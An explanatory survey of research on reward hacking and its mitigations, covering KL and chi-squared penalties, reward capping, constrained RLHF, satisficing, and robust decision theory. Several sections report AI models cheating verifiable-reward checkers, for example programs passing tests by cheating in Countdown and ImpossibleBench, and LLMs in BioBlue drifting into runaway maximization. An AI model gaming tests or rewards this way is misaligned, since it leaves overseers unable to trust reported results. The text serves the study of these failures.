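| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous in every setting, so even the ordinary KL penalty helped a great deal. The chi-squared penalty helped most in the glucose and tomato settings. For the chatbot, its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic setting, the result was only modestly better than the base policy and far short of what training on the true reward achieved.

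These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers report results at the strength that worked best by true reward, which a designer usually can't measure in full. The chi-squared penalty tends to work over a wider range of strengths, and the theorem suggests starting with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the proxy multiplied by √(1 − r²). But it is harder to use, because nobody can calculate the divergence over situations directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its outputs to estimate the divergence.

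### Tuning selection after training

A designer who has already trained a model can still limit how strongly to select its answers for high proxy scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune, a procedure that sets this limit using a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes the average true score.

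Soft best-of-n draws n answers and favours those with high proxy scores, without always taking the top one. Its selection is strong enough when, among the answers it picks at that strength, a higher proxy rank no longer goes with higher true value.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy correct for most answers but reversed its relationship with true value among the top 5 percent. Soft best-of-n with the best setting scored 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels. Tuning again found the peak where one existed. The best setting was no selection when the proxy was misleading from the start.

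Best-of-Poisson imitates a KL-penalized policy without training it. It draws a random number of answers, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When scores are expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. A designer can therefore try many penalty strengths by changing the average number of draws, instead of training a new model for each.

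HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true value has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true value, but it fails for some of them. Suppose true value is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for the rest. The average true value under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.86 at n = 2,000. The theorem holds if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A designer who isn't sure of that should test a wide range of settings before trusting the first peak.

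### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Limits on n or KL divergence apply to good and bad answers alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead mark down only the answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. They identify these by measuring how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score.

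They drew 512 answers to each question from a small language model and compared ways of choosing one. The percentages show how often the chosen answer was correct:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

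On GSM8K, the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3 percent with fewer answers. Adding the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak to 82.6 percent. Yu and colleagues trained the prediction network only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other tests.

The reward model looks less useful given the last column, where choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding strange answers, which are often wrong in mathematics. The penalty would be less suitable for tasks where the best answer is unusual, and it would miss an exploit that looks ordinary.

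Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold reward model like OpenAI's. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues note that ensembles require more computation and cite a later finding that they still fail when all their members share an error.

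Ono and colleagues use a single reward model and give less weight to answers whose effect on training could be reversed by a small error in that model. In their training method, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average for its group and less likely if it scores below. For each answer, they calculate Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer across that average. If the designer allows for errors of size ε, the answer's weight is 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80 percent of its influence, while one with Δ = 0.125 keeps 20 percent. This method beat the alternatives in most of their comparisons, again according to a gold reward model. It protects against small errors in the final layer, but it may not help when the reward model is confidently wrong.

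### Training on checkable answers

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent RLVR work has generally removed the KL penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. It cites the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but notes that the developers of Kimi kept a penalty to make training more stable.

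Smaller projects also differ on whether to penalize KL divergence from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) both use this penalty, with the starting model frozen. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes an objective without it. All three use clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update. Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still move it far from the starting model. The training record in *Olmo 3* (2025) shows KL divergence growing gradually as the reward rises.

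One reason for relaxing the limit is the belief that a checker is harder to fool than a reward model. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes ground-truth rewards as avoiding the overoptimization risks of learned ones. This is reasonable for a mathematical answer that is either right or wrong, but much less convincing for code, where a model can pass the tests by cheating, as many did in ImpossibleBench.

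Keeping the penalty may not stop this cheating either. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), researchers first trained models on human examples, then trained them with a checker and a KL penalty to write code for Countdown, a number puzzle. The models cheated more than 96 percent of the time at every penalty strength tested. A method that continued training on human demonstrations alongside the checker reduced cheating to 1 percent. The researchers suggest that the penalty failed because it compares text piece by piece, and a cheating program can reuse most of the pieces of an honest one.

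*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a more basic reason. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. Suppose the starting model passes a test 4 percent of the time, 3 percent honestly and 1 percent by cheating. At every β, the best policy cheats in a quarter of its passes. If a weak penalty lets it pass almost every time, it cheats about 25 percent of the time. A strong penalty reduces cheating only by reducing honest passes in the same proportion.

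The result describes the ideal policy for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to cheat on one can change its behaviour on another, and the ratio can move either way. Pooling the prompts can also mislead. When the researchers did this, the share of passes that involved cheating rose by 5.7 percentage points even under the ideal policy, because passes increased faster on prompts where cheating was already common. For a designer using a pass-or-fail checker, finding out how the starting model passes its tests may therefore matter more than tuning β.

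Cheating learned from a flawed checker can also spread to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on harder programming problems after RLVR on the number puzzle. Up to 14 percent of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. None of these experiments measures how much more a model cheats when the KL penalty is removed from a major developer's training recipe, so it is still unknown how much protection developers lost by dropping it.

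*Gradient Regularization* proposes replacing the limit on how far a model moves from its starting point with a penalty on policies whose reward would change sharply if their parameters changed slightly. The researchers chose this penalty because they found that this sensitivity increased as reward hacking began. In one experiment without such a penalty, a model trained on mathematics kept improving on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones. Adding the new penalty prevented this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cautions that the theory linking low sensitivity to an accurate proxy requires, among other things, that similar actions have similar true rewards. Code often doesn't meet this condition, since changing a single character can turn a correct program into a wrong one.

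## Combining several bounded objectives

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model as a whole, but designers usually want several things from a model, and these become good enough at different times. An assistant's answers may become polite enough long before they become accurate enough. If the designer adds the two scores, the model keeps earning reward for extra politeness after its answers are already polite enough. Limiting each score separately avoids this, much as Cyert and March's firms treat each goal as its own constraint.

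### Four ways to limit a component

Suppose a household robot divides its working day between cleaning, for a hours, and cooking, for b hours. The designer gives it 2 points for each hour of cleaning and 1 for each hour of cooking. A robot that maximizes 2a + b cleans all day, and nobody eats. The designer could change the reward in four ways:

- A cap pays nothing beyond a certain level. With a cap of four hours on each task, the reward is 2 × min(a, 4) + min(b, 4).
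- Diminishing returns pay less for each further hour, for example 2 × ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b).
- A set point penalizes too much as well as too little, for example −2 × (a − 4)² − (b − 4)². Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, as when a body keeps its temperature steady.
- A threshold constraint maximizes one quantity and requires a minimum of the others. Here the robot could maximize 2a subject to b ≥ 4.

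The table shows the hours of cleaning and cooking that each rule produces when the robot has 6, 10 or 20 hours to work.

| Rule | 6 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Cap | 4 and 2 | At least 4 of each | At least 4 of each |
| Diminishing returns | 4.3 and 1.7 | 7 and 3 | 13.7 and 6.3 |
| Set point | 3.3 and 2.7 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Threshold | 2 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 16 and 4 |

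The rules differ most when the robot has time to spare. With 20 hours available, the set point makes it leave 12 unused. The cap makes it indifferent about those 12 hours, so what it does with them depends on its tie-breaker. Diminishing returns keep the two tasks in balance, but another hour of work always adds some value. The threshold limits how much cooking is required, but cleaning still has no limit.

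Unused hours matter because a maximizer takes resources from anything its proxy leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved. Diminishing returns and threshold constraints don't remove the incentive to do this. In this example, only the set point reliably leaves hours unused.

When time is short, the robot sacrifices cooking under the cap, since cooking earns less reward, but spreads the shortage over both tasks under the set point. Under the threshold, it protects cooking at the expense of cleaning. With fewer than four hours, the robot could not meet the threshold and would face the same pressure as any agent with a target it cannot reach.

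A set point can also lead to needless corrections, since a robot that must keep a room at exactly 20 degrees gains a little from every tiny adjustment. The designer can allow a band of one degree on either side with the reward −max(0, |x − 20| − 1)², where x is the temperature. The robot then loses nothing at 19.5 degrees and 4 points at 17. It may still work hard to reduce the chance of the temperature leaving the band, like the AI that posted a guard on its pink car.

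*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) suggests using set points for needs that have a right amount, such as eating, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals that serve as means to something else, such as saving money.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

Engineers often enforce a threshold with a multiplier, a weight that changes during training. In the robot's case, the reward becomes

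2a + λ × (b − 4).

The training procedure raises the weight λ while the robot cooks for less than four hours and lowers it, but never below zero, while the robot cooks for more. The designer can therefore set the four-hour standard directly instead of guessing the weight that produces it. If the robot would cook for five hours anyway, λ falls to zero and the constraint no longer binds.

This method may satisfy the threshold only on average. Each hour of cooking earns λ points and each hour of cleaning earns 2, so the robot cleans all day when λ is slightly below 2 and cooks all day when it is slightly above. If λ hovers around 2 and the robot cooks for the full ten-hour day on four days out of ten, it averages four hours of cooking a day, but the family goes hungry on the other six days. Combining the multiplier with diminishing returns or a KL penalty gives a steadier compromise because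 the robot no longer switches between extremes.

### Capping the score of each answer

A cap can be very effective against an exploit that scores higher than honest work. In the earlier KL example, where a useful answer scored 1 and a rare exploit scored 3, the best policy under a weak penalty (β = 0.2) almost always used the exploit. Capping each answer's score changes this:

| Cap on the score | Useful answers | Exploits |
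|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 57% | 42% |
| 1 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.4% |

With a cap of 1, the exploit scores no higher than a useful answer, so the policy keeps the starting model's ratio of 200 useful answers to one exploit. A cap of 2 still rewards the exploit more than a useful answer, and a cap of 0.5 weakens the incentive to be useful. The best cap is therefore the score of a good honest answer. This cap works here because exploits were rare in the starting model. If they had been as common as useful answers, any cap of 1 or below would have left them that common.

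Wang and colleagues include bounded rewards among the current defences against strong optimization. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several versions. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score r with

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model to the same prompt. An answer that merely equals the starting model's gets 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. Early improvements therefore earn a lot, while a jump from 4 points ahead to 6 adds less than 0.02.

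Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with each method for one pass through the data. They then used another AI model to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, correcting for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% |
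| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved. The ceiling rose with the average score as the model learned to exploit the reward model. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate.

The gap between 0.1 and 70.8 percent exaggerates what a designer would gain from PAR. These runs used a very weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005, and a separate comparison showed that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking. The table also compares models at the end of training, when the unprotected one had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues report that PAR did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. The reward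 curve levelled off while the model was good, which provided a usable signal to stop.

Some of PAR's benefit may come from making training more stable rather than from removing the incentive to exploit. The main training algorithm in the study, PPO, uses a second network called a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. It also made little difference to Qwen3-4B, which improved steadily with or without it. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the comparisons and preferred the PAR-trained model about 70 percent of the time, close to the AI judge's figure. They did not judge a model trained on the original score.

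### Finding where each score stops helping

A designer who combines several reward models needs a limit for each. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were the first to study overoptimization in such combinations. For each reward model, they looked for the score beyond which the model stops being a useful guide to quality, sometimes called its proxy point. They then trained the language model with a multiplier on each score to keep the score from passing that point. The multipliers also set the relative weights of the scores, which designers otherwise have to choose by hand.

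Moskovitz and colleagues found that the point at which raising a component score starts to make answers worse depends heavily on how the component scores are correlated. Scores for detail and politeness, for example, may both rise with length. A model trained for detail alone might reach a detail score of 8 before its answers become tedious. If it is also trained for politeness, the added pleasantries might make its answers tedious at a detail score of 6. A limit found for one score in isolation may therefore be wrong for the combination.

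*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the turning point for a single reward model. The researchers trained models against it several times without a KL penalty, plotted the results against a gold reward model, and took the most cautious of the turning points. In a new run, they trained the language model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the starting model. This combines a target with a tie-breaker that favours familiar behaviour.

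In the earlier KL example without a cap, useful answers were most common at about β = 0.5, where the average score was about 1.0, so a designer would set the target for the average there. The policy that reaches this target with the least KL divergence is the same one that β = 0.5 produces, and nearly half of its score comes from exploits. With one reward model, then, a target for the average achieves no more than a well-chosen penalty. Capping each answer's score does much better in this example because a few exploits can no longer make up for many useless answers.

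Separate targets are more useful when there are several reward models, because a single β can't limit one score while letting another rise. Finding these targets through repeated training runs takes a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for them during a single run.

### Thresholds without retraining

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a trained model is generating text. Its method, SITAlign, was inspired by Simon's account of satisficing. Before adding each token (a word or part of a word), SITAlign takes ten likely candidates and estimates how a complete answer continuing from each would score. It ranks candidates higher if they raise the main score, but a multiplier gives more weight to any secondary score at risk of missing its threshold. It also applies a KL penalty.

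To justify using a threshold, the researchers sorted a model's answers by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score above −12 seemed unnecessary. But this figure comes from ordinary answers. Answers that a system has steered towards a passing score may be harmless less often, because the steering also favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

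SITAlign's best-known result is a helpfulness score 22.3 percent higher than that of multi-objective decoding (MOD). SITAlign maximized helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness, while MOD maximizes a weighted mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each method was scored by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as a baseline model's. MOD did better on harmlessness, so the 22.3 percent measures how much helpfulness SITAlign gained by accepting less harmlessness. Different weights might also have made MOD more helpful and less harmless.

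The harmlessness standard was also low, because SITAlign's answers had to match or beat the baseline in only half of the comparisons. The formula constrains only the expected score. If half of the possible answers score −16 and half score −8, they average −12 and meet the threshold, although half fall well below it. A designer who wants every answer to pass would have to reject each answer that scores below the threshold.

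Raising the threshold made answers somewhat more harmless and less helpful, and the harmlessness rating eventually levelled off. This supports the idea that a secondary goal can be met well enough rather than maximized. Helpfulness had no upper limit, so the system could still exploit a flaw in the helpfulness reward model. The researchers left open whether this kind of satisficing reduces overoptimization.

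### A robot that hides the dirt

Some designers constrain known forms of cheating instead. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a simulated room of 25 cells with four piles of dirt and a bin. A robot can carry piles to the bin one at a time or cover a pile with a rug. The proxy is the number of cells that look clean to a sensor, so covering a pile raises it as much as removing the pile. The true reward counts only piles that reach the bin.

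Osei defined a cost of 1 for each pile the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying a pile when time runs out. If "proxy" means the increase in clean-looking cells, then

proxy = true reward + cost.

This follows because every pile that has disappeared from view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip. If the designer could stop the cost from ever exceeding 1, and three piles had disappeared, at least two would have to be in the bin. A robot that did nothing would also stay within that limit, so the limit ensures that at most one of the piles that disappear is outside the bin, but it doesn't ensure that the robot cleans up any.

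The experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost, without a hard limit or an adjustable multiplier. Covering a pile therefore earned 1 − 2 = −1. After training, the two robots produced these results:

| Result of the final run | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking cells (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
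| Piles in the bin (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |

The table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the penalty. The penalized robot trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Half of every batch of the penalized robot's training data also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the other robot didn't get. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the penalized robot's true reward fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. The demonstrations may explain much of the difference. A fair comparison would give both robots the same demonstrations and training time, and use more than the single room layout that Osei used.

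Some of the reported numbers also conflict with the description. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the penalized robot had a cost of 1 and covered nothing, so it must have been holding a pile at the end. The timing of the penalty may explain this. Training discounted rewards by 5 percent per step, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for only 2 × 0.95^14 ≈ 0.98, less than the 1 point for picking up the pile. For the other robot, a final count of 23 means three piles had disappeared from view, but Osei counts only two when checking the identity.

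A larger problem, even if the experiment were perfect, is that Osei knew every exploit in advance. The identity is exact because the cost covers every way to fool the sensor in the simulated world. If the robot could also put tape over the sensor, it could raise the proxy without increasing the cost. Designers of real systems can write a constraint like this only for exploits they have already found.

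### Drifting away from a bounded goal

A bounded objective protects against extreme behaviour only if the system keeps to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do so by describing bounded goals to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, it received the current levels and the rewards it had just earned.

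In one task, two models each had to keep a single internal level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Consuming food raised the level, and the only way to lower it was to wait. Both models usually managed this. They did much worse with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. They often began well, then pushed one level far above its target even though the reward penalized the excess.

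In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for the first few steps. By step 31, it had started raising its consumption for one of them by 5 units at a time (15, 20, 25, 30). By step 99, it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and that level was almost 11,000 above its target.

Another task offered two resources with diminishing returns and let the model collect ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into one resource. It finished with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other. At those totals, with a logarithmic reward, one more unit of the neglected resource would have been worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the favored one. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results considerably, but even with this hint, one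 GPT-4o mini run finished with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples and full records but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and may favour either goal. Their annotated files allow a rough estimate because they contain only runs with failures and appear to give each run its own numbered sheet. Going by those numbers, at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two levels had some failure, as did at least six of Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten runs with diminishing returns and no hint. The researchers also counted milder faults, such as needless switching between actions, so these are not rates of runaway maximization.

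Both models date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Three Laws, the research collective behind the study, had posted no repeat on newer models as of July 2026, so the rate at which current models would fail these tests is unknown. The ExploitGym agents also took extreme measures to reach a finite goal, but they had not lost track of their task.

One possible explanation is that the models copied their own recent actions. A model that has just consumed 15, 20 and 25 units may write 30 next because that continues the sequence, whatever the task requires. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training on a simple sum of several rewards may teach models to favour extremes. A later abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one goal. Hiding the record of past actions would help test the copying explanation, since the models didn't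 need that record for these tasks.

The runs show that a model can receive a bounded goal, follow it correctly for dozens of steps and then behave like a maximizer. In one GPT-4o mini run, the lasting rise began only at step 42, so a 40-step test would have missed it. The results don't show that training with caps or set points would fail, because the models read about their rewards in text and weren't trained on them. Three Laws published a research agenda for such training in December 2025.

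If a program can measure a quantity, the designer doesn't have to rely on the model to respect the bound. A few lines of code could have blocked consumption while a level was above its target. The run that ended 11,000 units too high would then have stayed within a few units of 100, apart from random changes and the size of the last permitted meal.

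## Safety margins against changed conditions

Brittleness, unlike gaming, can occur even when the objective is exactly right, as with the robot that skids on a wet floor. A designer can tell the two apart by checking whether the behaviour was acceptable under the training conditions. If it was, the policy needs a wider safety margin; otherwise, the objective is flawed.

### Steady systems that suddenly collapse

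Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is a system's tendency to return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance and to fluctuate little, while resilience is its ability to absorb a large disturbance without changing into a different kind of system. The spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada are unstable but resilient. Outbreaks of an insect, the spruce budworm, periodically kill much of the mature fir, which gives spruce and birch room to survive alongside the fir.

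Lake Michigan's trout fishery was steady but not resilient. From 1898 to 1940, it produced around six million pounds of lake trout a year. Catches then rose for four years, so anyone judging the fishery by its catch would have thought it healthiest just before catches collapsed. By the 1950s, the trout were nearly extinct there. One proposed trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after a canal was built. Lampreys were still rare at the time, but Holling argues that fishing had already left the trout unable to withstand even a small increase in deaths.

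In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) defines engineering resilience as resistance to disturbance and speed of return to equilibrium, and ecological resilience as the size of the disturbance a system can survive. Managers who increase engineering resilience can reduce ecological resilience. In African grasslands, for example, wild herds graze in intense bursts, which helps drought-resistant grasses compete with more productive ones. When ranchers keep a steady, moderate number of cattle, the grazing favours the productive grasses. The land yields more at first, but a drought can then turn it into shrubland.

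Holling found a similar pattern in animals. Land animals that do not regulate their temperature internally can survive body temperatures spanning about 40°C, compared with about 20°C for birds and mammals. Birds and mammals flourish anyway because they have five overlapping ways to correct their temperature, such as evaporating water and generating heat. Tight control can therefore be safe if a system has several ways to correct deviations. An AI system trained with a set point may need deliberate practice at recovering from large deviations, because a policy that stays near its target throughout training rarely experiences them.

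### A forest designed for the wrong fires

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle showed how optimization can create fragility. In their model, a planner places trees on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark then burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The planner knows where sparks are likely and tries to maximize the average number of trees that survive. Good layouts have small blocks of trees where sparks are common and large blocks where they are rare, separated by firebreaks. More than 90 percent of the grid can then hold trees that survive.

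Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimized tolerance. The forest withstands the fires it was designed for but is extremely sensitive to unexpected changes. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread into the next block. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones.

A smaller example shows what a margin costs. Suppose a planner divides a forest of 100 hectares into 12 blocks. The northern and southern halves have equal areas, and 90 percent of sparks land in the north. A fire burns one block. With n blocks in the north and m in the south, the average loss in hectares is

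0.9 × 50/n + 0.1 × 50/m.

| Blocks in north and south | Average loss as forecast | Average loss if 90% of sparks land in the south | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| 8 and 4 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 7 and 5 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 6 and 6 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The first layout is best if the forecast holds. Moving one block to the south loses 0.2 hectares if the forecast holds but saves 3.7 if the pattern reverses, so the move is worthwhile if the chance of a reversal is above about 5 percent. Each further move loses more and saves less.

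Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, measured a similar drop in yield in a larger version of the forest model. They gave the planner a strong aversion to large losses, which eliminated fires that burn the entire forest. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with one degree of aversion and to 0.888 with a stronger one. They conjectured that this aversion would also protect the forest if the pattern of sparks changed, because the largest blocks would be smaller, but they did not test this. They warned that the drop in yield could be larger in other models.

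### Fixing the result and maximizing the margin

A planner may have no idea how likely the pattern is to change. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for such cases. Its main rule is robust satisficing: set the lowest acceptable result, then choose the option that still achieves it under the largest error in the forecast. If R(q, u) is the result of option q under conditions u, and r is the required result, the robustness of q is the largest h for which

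R(q, u) ≥ r for every u within distance h of the forecast.

Technion's *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), a set of lecture notes, applies this to a beam whose load may differ from the forecast by up to h at any point. Suppose a beam supported at both ends can carry an even load of 10 kilonewtons per metre before it fails. If the forecast is an even load of 6, the beam's robustness is 4, the largest h it can withstand. Calculating this doesn't require the probability of any particular load.

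The option with the best forecast may not be the most robust. Suppose a warehouse robot can use a fast controller or a careful one. The fast controller is forecast to make 120 deliveries a day, but it loses 4 deliveries for each percentage point that the floor's grip falls below the estimate. The careful one is forecast to make 100 and loses 1 per point. The table shows how large an error in the grip estimate each can tolerate.

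| Required deliveries | Fast controller | Careful controller |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 95 | 6.25 points | 5 points |
| 110 | 2.5 points | Cannot meet it |

If 80 deliveries are enough, the careful controller is twice as robust as the fast one, despite its lower forecast. But if 95 are required, the fast controller is more robust. Robust satisficing therefore favours caution only when the requirement is low enough.

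Robust satisficing can also lead to a different choice from worst-case planning. If the error could be as large as 10 points, the fast controller might make only 80 deliveries and the careful one 90, so a worst-case planner would choose the careful one. A robust satisficer who needs 95 would choose the fast one because, although neither can guarantee 95, the fast controller reaches it over a wider range of errors.

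*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) applies the rule to everyday choices. Someone saving for retirement, for example, could look for the investment strategy that produces a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, instead of the one with the highest expected return. Simon recommended satisficing because people can't calculate the best option, but Schwartz and colleagues recommend it even for someone with unlimited computing power, because the necessary probabilities may not exist. They acknowledge that their decision-maker still maximizes confidence in a good enough result. An AI system that maximized this confidence without limit could behave like the one that posted a guard on its pink car.

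### What if the forecast is badly wrong?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that robust satisficing starts from the estimate that is in doubt. The calculation expands outward from that estimate and stops at the first failure, so it leaves out all conditions further away. Sniedovich (2007) proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that enlarging the range of possible conditions beyond that first failure does not change the answer.

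In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two investments. If their forecast values are 16 and 14 and the investor needs 10, the most robust split is 60 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second, with a margin of about 7.2. If both forecasts are 20, the best split is half and half, and the margin almost doubles to 14.1. The investor has no good reason to trust either margin without a good reason to trust the forecasts used to calculate it.

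Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the theory does not assume the forecast is correct. It measures how wrong the forecast can be before the result becomes unacceptable, and the range of errors it considers usually has no upper limit. Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probability of success.

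The reply answers the charge that the theory covers only small errors, but not the problem that robustness is measured only up to the first failure. Suppose a third controller makes 90 deliveries at every error up to 50 points, except between 8 and 9 points, where the robot vibrates and has to stop. If the requirement is 80 deliveries, this controller's robustness is 8, so the rule ranks it below the fast controller, which fails at every error above 10. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), from a website critical of the theory, gives a similar counterexample.

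This problem does not affect the comparison between the fast and careful controllers at 80 deliveries. The careful one succeeds wherever the fast one does and in other conditions too, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. The third controller and the fast one each succeed in some conditions where the other fails, so choosing between them requires some view of which errors are likely. *Tough enough?* (2022) raises the question of whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people tacitly assume such probabilities. A designer can partly address Sniedovich's objection by repeating the calculation from several very different forecasts and looking for failures beyond the first.

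### Planning for worse conditions

In machine learning, the standard way to plan for a wrong forecast is to use a robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, the available actions, and the probabilities of what happens next. A robust one allows a set of possible values for those probabilities. The usual aim, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst probabilities in the set.

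Suppose a robot can take a short route across a wet floor, earning 10 if it gets through and losing 30 if it slips, or a longer dry route that always earns 7. If the chance of slipping is 5 percent, the short route earns 8 on average. If the chance could be as high as 15 percent, the short route might average only 4, so the robust policy takes the dry route. A robust-satisficing approach would instead set a required average return, say 6, and look for the policy that still meets it under the largest error in the estimated chance of slipping. It would also choose the dry route, which always returns more than 6, because the short route falls below 6 once the chance of slipping exceeds 10 percent.

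Worst-case planning can be far too cautious. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a common version that guards against an imaginary adversary who picks the worst probabilities separately for every situation and action. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it allows combinations that could never happen. Suppose a delivery robot must pass through ten corridors, and at most one is wet from cleaning. If the chance of slipping is 1 percent in a dry corridor and 15 percent in a wet one, the robot has at most a 22 percent chance of slipping. The adversary can make all ten corridors wet, which raises the chance to 80 percent, and a robot that planned for that might make no deliveries at all.

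Constraint tightening is a simpler method, in which the designer gives the planner a stricter limit than the real one. If the real constraint is g(x) ≤ b and disturbances can raise g(x) by at most m, the planner must satisfy

g(x) ≤ b − m.

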